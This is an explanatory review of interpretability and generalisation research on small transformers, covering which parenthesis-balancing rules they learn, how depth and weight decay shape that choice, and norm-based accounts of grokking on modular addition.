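# Which generalising rules small transformers learn on formal tasks, and how weight decay and depth shape them

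## Rules, shortcuts and the tests that tell them apart

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. Training adjusts its numerical weights step by step until its answers match the ones supplied in the examples. Researchers who want to know exactly what such a network has learned often study very small transformers on formal tasks, where an exact rule over symbols determines the correct answer. Examples include judging whether a string of parentheses is balanced, adding numbers modulo a prime, continuing an integer sequence and composing functions.

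Even if a network answers every training example on a formal task correctly, we may not know what it has learned. In the strict sense, a rule is a procedure that gives the right answer on every training input and a definite answer on all others. Several rules may fit the same examples but give different answers on other kinds of input. Researchers are running a growing number of experiments to find out which of these rules small transformers learn and why.

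### Three ways to judge a string of parentheses

For a string of n parentheses, let o(j) be the number of opening parentheses among the first j symbols and c(j) the number of closing ones. The running balance is o(j) − c(j). In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) draw each string as a path that steps up at "(" and down at ")", so the path's height is the running balance.

Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, describe three procedures that small transformers apply to such strings:

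- **Equal-Count** accepts a string if the running balance ends at zero, o(n) − c(n) = 0. The order of the symbols makes no difference.
- **Nested** accepts a string if the running balance ends at zero and never drops below zero on the way, o(j) − c(j) ≥ 0 for every j. This is the ordinary notion of well-formed brackets.
- **First-Symbol** accepts a string if it begins with "(". Nothing after the first symbol matters.

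| String | Running balance | Equal-Count | Nested | First-Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accept | accept | accept |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | accept | reject | accept |
| `)(()` | −1, 0, 1, 0 | accept | reject | reject |

The string `(())` doesn't distinguish the three procedures, because they all accept it. Of the other two strings, a model that accepts both behaves like Equal-Count, a model that rejects both behaves like Nested, and a model that accepts only `())(` behaves like First-Symbol. A model that accepts only `)(()` would match none of the three.

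### What the training examples leave open

There are sixteen parenthesis strings of length four. Two are well nested, `(())` and `()()`. Ten have unequal counts. The last four, `())(`, `)(()`, `)()(` and `))((`, have equal counts but are not well nested. Suppose a researcher withholds those four and trains a network on the other twelve. Every training string then satisfies both Equal-Count and Nested, or neither, so the two rules give the same answers and have the same training error. Adding more strings of this kind would not change that.

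These are not the only candidates. The four withheld strings can be answered in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and each way gives a different function that fits the twelve training strings perfectly. With strings of up to 40 symbols, there are vastly more such functions. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) uses the term inductive bias for whatever leads a learner to one generalisation rather than another.

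Half of the strings in Li and colleagues' training data pass both candidate rules, equal counts and correct nesting, and half fail both. Strings made by the same process as the training data are in-distribution (ID) data. A high score on new ID strings shows that a network has done more than memorise, but not which of the two rules it follows. Researchers can test that with out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which are inputs of a kind left out of training and chosen so that the candidate rules disagree. Li and colleagues used 1,000 strings with equal counts and incorrect nesting.

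They score these strings by Nested, under which the right answer is always "reject". A network that follows Nested scores 100%, and one that follows Equal-Count scores 0%. A score of 0% therefore shows that the network is consistently applying a different rule. First-Symbol scores about 55%, because half of all equal-count strings begin with ")", and all of those are badly nested. Among equal-count strings of length 2m, a fraction 1/(m + 1) is well nested, and all of these begin with "(". Excluding them raises the share beginning with ")" from one half to (m + 1)/(2m), which is 55% at length 20. Random guessing would score 50%, so the average score can hardly distinguish First-Symbol from guessing, although the answers to individual strings can.

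This design was used to study syntax before it was applied to parentheses. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* trained networks to turn statements into questions. "The child will sing" becomes "Will the child sing?" whether the learner moves the main verb's auxiliary or the first auxiliary in the sentence. "The child who can read will sing" separates the two rules, since moving the first auxiliary yields "Can the child who read will sing?" The training set left out sentences on which the rules differ, so a network's answers to them showed which rule it favoured. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) used the same task to compare newer network architectures.

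A shortcut is a simpler procedure that agrees with the intended rule on much or all of the training data but fails elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could therefore have sorted them by shape, position or number of white pixels. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned the objects' positions instead of their shapes.

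Geirhos and colleagues add that the observer chooses which solution is the intended one. This holds for parentheses too, where Equal-Count is a perfectly good rule that becomes a shortcut only once someone decides that nesting is the intended rule. First-Symbol is a weaker case because it is right on only about 75% of the training strings. It gets all the positive ones right, since a well-nested string must begin with "(", but only half of the negative ones. Strictly speaking, it is a shortcut and not a rule, and no network that fits the training data can be relying on it there. It can still determine the answers to unfamiliar strings, as it does in some of Li and colleagues' networks.

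### How a small transformer reads a string

The network receives the string as a row of tokens. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the row consists of a beginning-of-sequence token, up to 40 parentheses, an end-of-sequence token, and enough padding to bring the total to 42 tokens. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that also carries information about the token's position.

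Attention moves information between positions. At position i an attention head gives each position j a weight A(i, j), and these weights are never negative and sum to one. The head's output is the weighted average

Σ A(i, j) · v(j), summed over all j ≤ i,

where v(j) is a vector that the head computes from the token at j. The limit j ≤ i is what makes the attention causal: a position draws only on itself and on earlier tokens. The weights depend on the tokens, so a head can concentrate on some and ignore others.

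Even a head with uniform attention helps with this task. Let v be +1 for "(", −1 for ")" and 0 for any other token. The average of v at position j is the running balance divided by the number of tokens averaged. Equal-Count depends only on whether this average is zero at the end of the string. Nested depends on its sign at every position, which is a first reason to suspect that depth matters.

Several heads run in parallel, each with its own weights. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately and can compute things an average cannot, such as whether a number is negative. The heads and the feed-forward block together form a layer, and depth is the number of layers. Heads in a second layer average over the results of the first. The last layer produces the network's answer at the end-of-sequence token, which follows all the parentheses and can therefore draw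 on the whole string. The networks of Li and colleagues have one to three layers and between 53,000 and 153,000 adjustable weights, which is tiny for language models.

### Weight decay, in two forms

At each training step an optimiser works out, from a batch of examples, how to change every weight so as to reduce the error. The learning rate η sets the size of the change. Weight decay adds a slight shrinkage. In its decoupled form the update is

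w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · (gradient step),

where λ is the strength of the decay. With the default settings in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, each weight loses one part in 100,000 per step. That is very little, but the shrinkage never stops, and only the gradient step can offset it. A weight that does nothing to reduce the error therefore drifts towards zero.

The older method, an L2 penalty, adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the error, so each weight's gradient g becomes g + λw. The two methods are equivalent under plain gradient descent, because w − η(g + λw) equals (1 − ηλ)w − ηg. But researchers usually train transformers with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient, including the penalty term λw, by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If two equal weights have gradients of typical size 10 and 0.1, the penalty shrinks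 the first a hundred times more slowly than the second. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that no choice of penalty strength makes the two methods equivalent for an optimiser that rescales gradients weight by weight. Their alternative, AdamW, applies the decay outside the division, so every weight shrinks by the same proportion.

The same λ in two papers can produce very different amounts of weight decay. Loshchilov and Hutter wrote the shrinkage factor as 1 − λ, while PyTorch and other major libraries use 1 − ηλ, as Wang and Aitchison (2024) point out in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*.

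The total shrinkage over a run depends on the learning rate η and the number of steps T as well as on λ. If the gradient step were zero, T steps would multiply a weight by (1 − ηλ)^T, which is close to e^(−ηλT). The product ηλT is the cumulative decay. Such a weight keeps about 37% of its size when ηλT = 1 and about 0.005% when ηλT = 10. Wang and Aitchison show that AdamW's weights are a moving average of past updates over roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps, so ηλT is also the number of these averaging windows in the run.

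Cumulative decay (ηλT) is useful for comparing runs that show grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises only much later. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) trained networks on addition and multiplication together, with η = 0.001. They generalised on addition after about 13,300 steps at λ = 1 and about 98,000 at λ = 0.1. The corresponding values of ηλT were 13.3 and 9.8, and the settings in between gave 8 to 9, so cumulative decay varied well under twofold while the number of steps varied about sevenfold. Without weight decay the networks never generalised. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) derived the same inverse relationship between training steps and ηλ for a simpler class of networks, then observed it in a one-layer transformer.

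Cumulative weight decay is still a rough measure because it ignores timing. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) held total decay constant on a task that requires composing two functions, and varied when during training the decay was applied. Applying it in the middle of training gave 85–91% accuracy on unseen pairs of functions, scored by the composition rule, compared with 10–15% when it was applied at the start.

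### Grokking, seeds, circuits and ablation

Grokking also occurs on parentheses. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on only 50 balanced strings to output the running balance at each position. With weight decay, the model generalised to new in-distribution strings after 600 to 1,400 steps, but without it the model did not generalise. A network can also change late in training from a surface rule to a hierarchical one when both fit the in-distribution data. This change, called structural grokking, is visible only on out-of-distribution data.

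A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights or the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed can give different results, so a single run is poor evidence of what a setting does. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained very small networks to add modulo 10, with ten seeds at each strength of weight decay (λ). Nine of the ten runs grokked at λ = 0.1, and two did at λ = 0. At λ = 1, the decay was so strong that none learned the task.

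A circuit is a set of parts in a network that together carry out one computation. Wang and Murfet describe the best-known example, the induction circuit in language models. When "the cat" appears early in a text and "the" appears again later, attention heads in two successive layers find the earlier "the" and copy the word that followed it, "cat".

Ablation means disabling or flattening part of a network to see whether its answers change. Li and colleagues, for instance, force every head to attend equally to all the tokens available to it and leave the rest of the network unchanged. If the answers to a set of strings change, the network was using its uneven attention on those strings.

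### Three answers to the question of what decides the rule

The first answer is weight decay. According to earlier work that Ali starts from, the scale of the initial weights and the strength of the decay together determine whether a transformer composes functions or memorises examples. On this view, decay steers training towards low-complexity solutions.

The second is depth. A rule may be easy to compute with two layers but impractical with one. Li and colleagues trained 270 networks, and no single-layer network learned Nested. They name depth and weight decay as the dominant factors.

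The third answer is the training data, as *Sometimes I am a Tree: Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization* (2024) argues. Ambiguous examples can still favour one rule over another. Wang and Murfet changed only the mix of training strings, and the share of networks that learned each rule shifted, although every string still had the same label under Equal-Count as under Nested.

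## What 270 small transformers learned about parentheses

Transformers whose training differs only in the random seed can learn different rules, so it takes many runs to see the effects of depth and weight decay. In *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (2024), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 transformers on the parentheses task and released the weights. Most of what follows comes from a 2025 paper in which Li and colleagues analysed these models more closely.

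### One task, many networks

Li and colleagues trained each network on 200,000 distinct strings, going through them five times in a different order each time. To make each string, they first drew a length from a binomial distribution with a mean of 20 and a maximum of 40, then chose uniformly at random among the strings of that length with the required property, such as correct nesting. They discarded duplicates, which makes long strings somewhat more common than under the binomial distribution, because there are few distinct short ones. For example, there are only two well-nested strings of length four.

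They varied five things and combined every choice with every other:

- **Depth:** one, two or three layers
- **Attention heads in each layer:** two or four
- **Weight decay:** λ = 0, 0.001 or 0.01
- **Initial weights:** five seeds
- **Data order:** three seeds

That gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 270 networks, with 30 for each of the nine combinations of depth and weight decay. Other settings stayed the same, including the learning rate (0.0001) and the size of each token's representation (64 numbers). All 270 networks succeeded by the usual standard of machine learning, reaching a stable accuracy of at least 99% on new ID strings within 900,000 examples.

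### Counting the OOD strings

The OOD strings can be counted exactly. In a badly nested string of length 2m with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, the running balance reaches −1 at some point. We flip every parenthesis up to and including the first such point. That part of the string had one extra ")" and now has one extra "(", so the whole string now has m + 1 opening and m − 1 closing parentheses.

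Every string with m + 1 opening and m − 1 closing parentheses comes from exactly one badly nested string in this way. Its running balance ends at 2, so it must reach +1, and flipping everything up to the first point where it does restores the original. So there are C(2m, m + 1) badly nested strings with m opening and m closing parentheses, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b positions out of a. For length four, this is C(4, 3) = 4, which matches the number of strings of that length whose labels the training data do not determine.

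Of the C(2m, m) equal-count strings of length 2m, C(2m, m + 1) are badly nested, a fraction m/(m + 1), and the remaining 1/(m + 1) are well nested. The 55% mark of First-Symbol follows from this split. It varies slightly with length, since First-Symbol rejects 60% of the badly nested strings at length 10, 55% at length 20 and 53% at length 30. Test-set lengths are concentrated around 20, and Li and colleagues found a share of about 55% there.

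The same flipping argument, applied where the running balance first reaches −2, shows that C(2m, m + 2) equal-count strings reach −2. At length 20, these make up three quarters of the badly nested strings. The other quarter reach −1 but no lower, and are presumably the hardest to tell from well-nested strings.

### How the networks scored

When OOD accuracy is measured against Nested, its distribution across the 270 networks has two peaks, one near 0% and a smaller one near 90%. Sixty-six networks (24%) accept all 1,000 OOD strings, so they follow Equal-Count on every one. Of these networks, 61 have one layer, none has two and five have three. Twenty-eight networks score 90% or more, but only three of them reject all 1,000 strings, which is what Nested requires.

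Li and colleagues give exact counts by depth but show the nine combinations of depth and weight decay as histograms. Most cells in this table therefore show only whether the networks fall above or below 50%.

| Layers | λ = 0 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | All 90 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One network at 0%; all the First-Symbol networks; none follows Nested | All 30 at 0% | All 30 at 0% | 61 at 0%; none at 90% or more |
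| 2 | Some below 50%, some above | Some below 50%, some above | All on the Nested side of 50% | None at 0%; 15 at 90% or more |
| 3 | Some below 50%, some above | Some below 50%, some above | Some below 50%, some above | 5 at 0%; 13 at 90% or more |

Two-layer networks lean strongly towards Nested. Only 2% of them score below 20%, and their most common score is about 90%. Three-layer networks spread over the whole range, and the largest group, 20 networks, scores below 10%. Li and colleagues describe the pattern as an inverted U, in which the preference for the hierarchical rule is absent at one layer, peaks at two and weakens at three.

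The inverted U is much clearer in the bulk of the scores than at the top. Fifteen two-layer networks and thirteen three-layer networks reach 90%, so adding a third layer barely changes the chance of a very high score. It does, however, make Equal-Count a common outcome again.

A network that scores 90% accepts about 100 of the 1,000 OOD strings. It could do so by misjudging fewer than half of the strings whose running balance dips only to −1, so it may be tracking the balance with a small error. Li and colleagues say such networks have approximately learned Nested, which seems fair.

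About 60% of the 270 networks don't clearly fit any of the three rules, Equal-Count, Nested and First-Symbol. On the OOD strings, 66 networks are at exactly 0%, 28 are at 90% or more, and a dozen or so follow First-Symbol, which leaves about 160. Li and colleagues nevertheless take their plot of all 270 as support for the view that a network either follows a rule or doesn't. They used t-SNE, which places networks with similar answers to the OOD strings close together, and found three clusters, one for each rule.

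The two peaks are real, but many networks fall between them. Some of these come close to following a rule. A network that accepts 98% of the OOD strings, for example, follows Equal-Count for most purposes. Others fit no rule cleanly, and Li and colleagues mention exemplar-based behaviour, in which a network's answer depends on how closely a string resembles particular training examples.

### Weight decay pulls in different directions

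To see what weight decay does, Li and colleagues compare the 30 networks trained without it at each depth with the 60 trained with it. The scores differ significantly at all three depths, with p far below 0.01 on the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. (The networks share a small set of seeds, so they are not fully independent of one another.)

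The central behavioural finding of the sweep is that the direction of weight decay's effect depends on depth. Non-zero weight decay increases the preference for Equal-Count in one-layer and three-layer networks, but increases the preference for Nested in two-layer networks. Weight decay therefore does not consistently favour either counting or hierarchy.

One-layer and three-layer networks prefer Equal-Count for different reasons. No one-layer network follows Nested, with or without decay, so decay only removes First-Symbol and other departures from Equal-Count. All 60 one-layer networks with decay end at exactly 0%. Three-layer networks can learn either rule, and decay shifts the balance between them. Two-layer networks already tend to learn Nested without decay, and they do so more reliably with it.

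Stronger decay also makes networks of the same depth more alike. Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that regularisation, which includes weight decay, gathers the scores into separate peaks. In the later paper they suggest that regularisation pushes networks towards the most common rules for their architecture. On their account, weight decay favours simple rules, but which rule is simplest depends on the architecture.

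This would explain the reversal at two layers, but the explanation is nearly circular. If the only evidence that Nested is simpler for a two-layer network is that weight decay favours it there, calling it simpler adds nothing to the finding. The explanation needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on which rule the networks learned.

These runs also used surprisingly little weight decay. A run would have at most a million steps, with one string per step, so the cumulative decay ηλT at the strongest setting would be at most 0.0001 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1. With 100 strings per batch, ηλT would be 0.01, and decoupled decay would shrink a weight that received no gradient by about 1% over the whole run. By comparison, the networks that grokked modular addition alongside multiplication needed an ηλT of about 8 to 13.

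Under the older L2 penalty, which Adam rescales separately for each weight, an idle weight could shrink to almost zero well before the end of a run. Any explanation of these results therefore depends a good deal on the form of weight decay used.

Wang and Murfet, working independently, repeated a small part of the sweep. They trained 100 new networks with three layers, four heads and λ = 0.001 on the original training distribution, using ten seeds for the initial weights and ten data orders. The scores again fell into two groups, with most networks following Equal-Count and some following Nested. Mean OOD accuracy, measured against the Nested rule, was 31%. If every network had scored either 0% or 90%, about a third would have had to score 90% to produce that mean.

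The original sweep had only 15 networks with this setting, so the new runs are much stronger evidence that identical hyperparameters (the settings researchers fix before training, such as depth and λ) can lead to either rule. The new runs don't test the effect of weight decay, because Wang and Murfet kept λ the same throughout this comparison.

### The networks that looked at the first symbol

The third cluster is one-layer networks trained without weight decay (λ = 0). They score about 55% on the OOD strings and give nearly the same answers as each other on individual strings, which is consistent with First-Symbol. The July 2025 version of the paper gives the number of these networks as 12 in one passage and as 15.6% of one-layer networks, or 14 of 90, in another. In both passages, all of them have one layer and no weight decay.

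The agreement between networks matters more here than the score, because it shows that they share a procedure. Two networks that each rejected a random 55% of the strings would agree on only about half of them (0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.5), whereas these networks agree almost completely.

Yet these networks can't be relying on First-Symbol for ID strings, because they classify more than 99% of them correctly. Li and colleagues propose that First-Symbol survives in a vestigial circuit, one that was useful early in training but is no longer needed for ID performance. They suggest that the network learns to suppress this circuit on ID strings but not on OOD strings, where it determines the answer.

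Such a circuit might form early because the network can get most training strings right by checking one symbol, long before it can count. Li and colleagues offer two further kinds of evidence.

First-Symbol survives only in networks trained without weight decay, which is consistent with earlier work suggesting that weight decay prunes vestigial circuits. Most one-layer networks also appear to go through a First-Symbol phase during training. In one-layer runs that end with Equal-Count, OOD accuracy often stays for a while at the level First-Symbol would produce, even after ID accuracy has reached 99%, before falling towards zero.

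The evidence from timing is limited because Li and colleagues measured accuracy throughout training but could check answers to individual strings at only five saved checkpoints. At those checkpoints, one-layer networks with an OOD accuracy between 54% and 56% almost always judged strings by the first symbol. Two-layer and three-layer networks also pass through that range, but they did not follow First-Symbol at their saved checkpoints. A score of 55% is therefore poor evidence that a deeper network follows First-Symbol, and even for one-layer networks the phases between checkpoints are an inference.

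The rule "accept a string if its counts are equal and it begins with '('" is also a simpler way to describe what these networks do. It is right on every training string, because well-nested strings meet both conditions and negative strings fail the first. The OOD strings all have equal counts, so the rule's answer on them depends only on the first symbol. A network that followed this rule everywhere would give exactly the answers that Li and colleagues observed, without switching procedures between familiar and unfamiliar strings.

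No further test string could separate the two descriptions, because every string of parentheses is well nested, has unequal counts, or has equal counts and bad nesting, and the two give the same answer in all three cases. They differ in what happens inside the network. A network that uses the combined rule checks the first symbol of every string, but the check never changes the answer to an ID string. If training removes the check, ID accuracy stays the same and the network is left with Equal-Count.

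The combined rule is therefore compatible with much of the vestigial-circuit hypothesis, including that the check arises early and disappears under weight decay. But it doesn't require a mechanism that suppresses the circuit only on ID strings. Researchers would have to find the circuit in the weights and disable it to learn which description is right.

### What the seeds change, and what the number of heads does not

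The random choice of initial weights or data order can strongly affect a network's OOD accuracy. Li and colleagues compared networks with the same hyperparameters that differed only in one of these two. The sweep has five seeds for the initial weights but only three for data order, so they picked three of the five at random to keep the comparison fair. Changing either one often shifted OOD accuracy by ten percentage points or more, and by more than 90 in the most extreme cases, while ID accuracy hardly changed.

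A gap of more than 90 points means that one network rejects nearly all the OOD strings and the other accepts nearly all of them. Two networks can start from identical weights, train on the same 200,000 strings with the same weight decay, and learn opposite rules because the strings came in a different order. Depth and weight decay change how likely each rule is, but in several of the nine combinations a single run could easily learn either rule. The networks' attention patterns on ID strings also give some indication of which rule a network has learned.

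Networks with two attention heads and networks with four showed no statistically significant difference in score at any depth (every p-value was above 0.05). Li and colleagues call this a test of width, but their networks all use 64 numbers for each token and divide them among the heads. Doubling the heads therefore halves the size of each and leaves the total number of weights unchanged, so the result doesn't show what would happen in a network with more numbers for each token.

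### Recurrent networks

Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a summary of what it has read. Every LSTM scored above 60% on the OOD strings by the Nested standard, and none learned Equal-Count. Li and colleagues conclude that LSTMs have a built-in preference for hierarchical rules and that transformers lack one, which agrees with earlier comparisons of the two designs.

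The task suits an LSTM, which can update a running balance of parentheses after every symbol and then needs to store only whether that balance ever fell below zero. A transformer passes no such summary from one symbol to the next, so it has to assemble the same information through attention.

Still, a score just over 60% is far from what Nested would produce and only slightly above what First-Symbol would. The lower bound is enough to show that no LSTM followed Equal-Count, but not that they all followed Nested.

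### Nested comes late

At the start of training, transformers tend to reject the OOD strings, so they can score well when judged by Nested before they have learned anything about nesting. These high scores rarely last. Li and colleagues suggest that the models reject these strings early on because the negative training strings are far more varied than the positive ones, which would make "reject" the more likely answer to an unfamiliar string.

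A network can settle into the Equal-Count rule as soon as it fits the ID strings. Networks that end with Nested usually take longer, often reaching it long after their ID accuracy has levelled off, which Li and colleagues identify as structural grokking. Deeper networks also vary more during training, perhaps because they can express more functions.

For this comparison, Li and colleagues count a network as settled once its OOD accuracy stays at or below 20%, or at or above 80%, for more than 99% of the rest of the run. 53% of the transformers had settled by 975,000 examples. The First-Symbol networks could never settle because their OOD accuracy stays near 55%, but they make up only a small part of the 47% that had not settled.

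The results may therefore depend on when training stopped. Every run ended after a million examples, and the last network to reach stable ID accuracy did so at 900,000. Networks that learn Nested tend to do so late, so some of the two-layer and three-layer networks with intermediate scores might have learned it with more training.

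## The view that weight decay favours rules with small weights

Networks that end up with Nested often reach it long after they have fitted the training strings. By then little training error remains, but weight decay is still shrinking every weight. On one view, this shrinkage determines which rule the network ends up with, because when several rules fit the training data equally well, training with decay moves towards the one that needs the smallest weights.

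Researchers usually measure the size of a network's weights by their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates how weight decay favours a rule with a small norm, using a model with two weights. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit this example. The weights (2, 0) double the first number and have a norm of 2, while (1, 1) add the two numbers and have a norm of about 1.41, the smallest of any pair that fits. The training error almost vanishes within about ten steps. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line of near-perfect fits for a few hundred steps until they are close to (1, 1), and the model can add numbers it has never seen.

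### Modular addition and its three phases

The best-known evidence from real networks comes from addition modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with learning rate η = 0.001 and weight decay λ = 1. The networks soon answered every training pair correctly, but their accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about step 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

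Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. It treats numbers as angles on a circle, so that adding numbers means adding angles, and going all the way round takes care of the "modulo 113". For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, the method has four steps:

1. The first weights turn a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. Attention and the feed-forward block combine these using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
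3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct.
4. The network adds up the results for several frequencies.

The last step matters because a single frequency separates the answers poorly. The closest wrong answer on the circle still scores 0.998, but waves of different frequencies peak together only at the correct answer. The main network used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing any one of them from its output made the error much larger, and removing everything except these five reduced the error by 70%.

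Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the network used at the end of training, so they could look for them earlier. To see how much the network relied on these frequencies, they removed them and measured the error on the training pairs. They also kept only these frequencies and measured how well the network did. They used the results to divide training into three phases.

During memorisation, up to step 1,400, the network fits the training pairs without using the five frequencies. During circuit formation, from step 1,400 to 9,400, it increasingly relies on them, but accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changes. During cleanup, from step 9,400 to 14,000, the network has already built the general method, the memorised answers disappear, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumps.

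The sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. These networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. Nanda and colleagues conclude that weight decay drives both phases, because the circular method solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does.

### Why a general rule can need smaller weights

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) turned this view into a theory with testable predictions. A network gives each possible answer a score and outputs the answer with the highest one. Even when the network gets every training example right, raising the scores of the correct answers still reduces the training loss slightly. Raising them usually takes larger weights, which weight decay opposes. A circuit that produces higher scores from the same weight norm is more efficient,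 so it ends up stronger once the pressure to reduce the loss and the pressure from weight decay balance.

On this theory, grokking needs a circuit that generalises and one that memorises, and the generalising circuit must be more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues built a small simulation from two lookup tables with adjustable strengths, and it showed grokking when all these conditions held. The error on unseen inputs never fell when they made the generalising table less efficient, and it fell without a delay when they made the two tables equally fast to learn.

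Which kind of circuit is more efficient should depend on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit has to store almost every new example, so it needs a larger norm as the data grow. A circuit that adds correctly already handles new examples, so it needs no change. Memorising should therefore be more efficient below some critical dataset size, and the general rule more efficient above it.

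To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on enough data that nearly all of their output came from the circular method. To produce the same scores, the memorising networks needed a larger norm when they had more data, but the others did not. Results varied considerably between seeds.

The theory also predicts that a network can lose a general rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs, then continued training them on only a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other pairs fell from nearly perfect to almost zero, which they call ungrokking. The strength of weight decay, λ, made almost no difference to the final accuracy. This fits the theory, in which λ affects how quickly a network changes but not which circuit is more efficient.

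Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended with middling accuracy on unseen pairs. This is weaker evidence for the theory, which allowed such results but did not require them.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, found that weight decay can stop a network from fitting wrong labels in its training data. They trained feed-forward networks on modular addition with 35% of the training labels wrong. Without regularisation, a network could learn all the wrong labels and still answer nearly every unseen pair correctly. With enough weight decay, accuracy on unseen pairs was 100%, while training accuracy fell to about 65% because the network gave the true answers to the mislabelled pairs.

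They also found that neurons with regular, wave-like weights supported addition, while the others stored the wrong labels. Removing the irregular neurons lowered accuracy on the mislabelled pairs but not on unseen ones, and removing the wave-like neurons first had the opposite effect. With weight decay, nearly all the neurons became wave-like.

This is strong evidence that decay penalises memorised exceptions. But the networks without regularisation also learned addition, so decay wasn't needed to find the rule in this experiment. With very strong decay, the network generalised but then lost the rule as its weights collapsed.

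### How long the shrinkage takes

If small weights decide the outcome, the rate of decay should help to predict when a network changes its rule. Suppose a shortcut has norm N_s and the later rule has a smaller norm N_r. If decay alone changes the weights, the norm shrinks just as a single idle weight does, to about N_s·e^(−ηλT) after T steps. Setting this equal to N_r gives

T = ln(N_s/N_r) / (ηλ).

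For a norm ratio of 3 and η = 0.001, the delay is about 11,000 steps at λ = 0.1 and about 2,750 at λ = 0.4, so quadrupling the weight decay cuts the delay to a quarter. The norm ratio matters less, since raising it from 3 to 9 only doubles the delay.

The formula gives the time the norm takes to fall, but a fall in norm alone may leave a network's answers unchanged. Varma and colleagues note that multiplying all the weights in a simple feed-forward network without bias terms by the same factor also multiplies all its scores by a common factor, so the highest score stays the highest. Decay may determine how fast the rule changes, but the rule can change only because the gradient step strengthens some weights more than others in response to the shrinkage.

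Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, measured the norms and delays in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 97, with η = 0.001 and ten seeds for each λ. Their averages allow a check of the simple formula:

| λ | Norm once memorised | Norm after grokking | Delay from the formula | Observed delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 116 | 44 | 9,700 steps | about 12,100 |
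| 0.3 | 101 | 31 | 3,900 steps | about 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 79 | 24 | 2,400 steps | about 2,100 |
| 1.0 | 51 | 16 | 1,100 steps | about 1,000 |

The agreement is good, but it is weaker evidence that the norm causes grokking than it seems. The formula uses the norm after grokking, which isn't known in advance. If the norm falls at roughly the rate set by decay, the formula will give roughly the right time for any event, whether or not the norm caused it. A fairer test uses only what is known when the network has memorised the data, and on this test Truong and colleagues report an average error of 35% over 60 seeds.

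They also found that no network grokked within 15,000 steps at λ = 0.01. This fits the formula, which gives about 110,000 steps for a norm ratio of 3. At λ = 2 only three of ten networks grokked, and at λ = 5 none did, because decay kept the weights too small from the start.

### From memorisation to shortcuts in general

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, extend the argument from memorisation to shortcuts of every kind. They assume that both a shortcut and a structured solution can fit the training data with zero error, that every shortcut has a larger norm than some structured solution, and that training reaches the shortcut first. They also assume that the error changes smoothly, that its gradient is zero at a perfect fit, and that the learning rate is small.

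From these assumptions they derive a delay proportional to ln(V_s/V_r)/(ηλ), where V is the squared norm. The result fixes the delay only up to a constant factor, so it doesn't give an exact number of steps. They also predict that weak decay leaves the shortcut in place, moderate decay replaces it after a delay, and strong decay prevents learning.

Most of the new experiments use photographs. In one, each of ten image classes had its own border colour, which matched the class in 95% of the training images. The test images had no borders, so a high score meant the network had learned to recognise the objects. A small network scored 58–69% with weak decay, 55–58% with moderate decay and 26–44% with strong decay, which doesn't show the predicted benefit of moderate decay. A larger network did show it, scoring 60%, 70% and 50% at λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The delay did not follow the formula.

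A more serious problem with the design is that the theory is about two solutions that both fit all the training data, but a network relying only on border colour would get 5% of these images wrong. Ordinary training error could therefore push it away from the shortcut. When Truong and Truong made the colour match the class every time, both solutions fitted perfectly, as the theory requires. With λ = 0.1, the network then scored 10% on images without borders, which is chance. The case closest to the theory therefore showed no move away from the shortcut, though a longer run might have ended differently.

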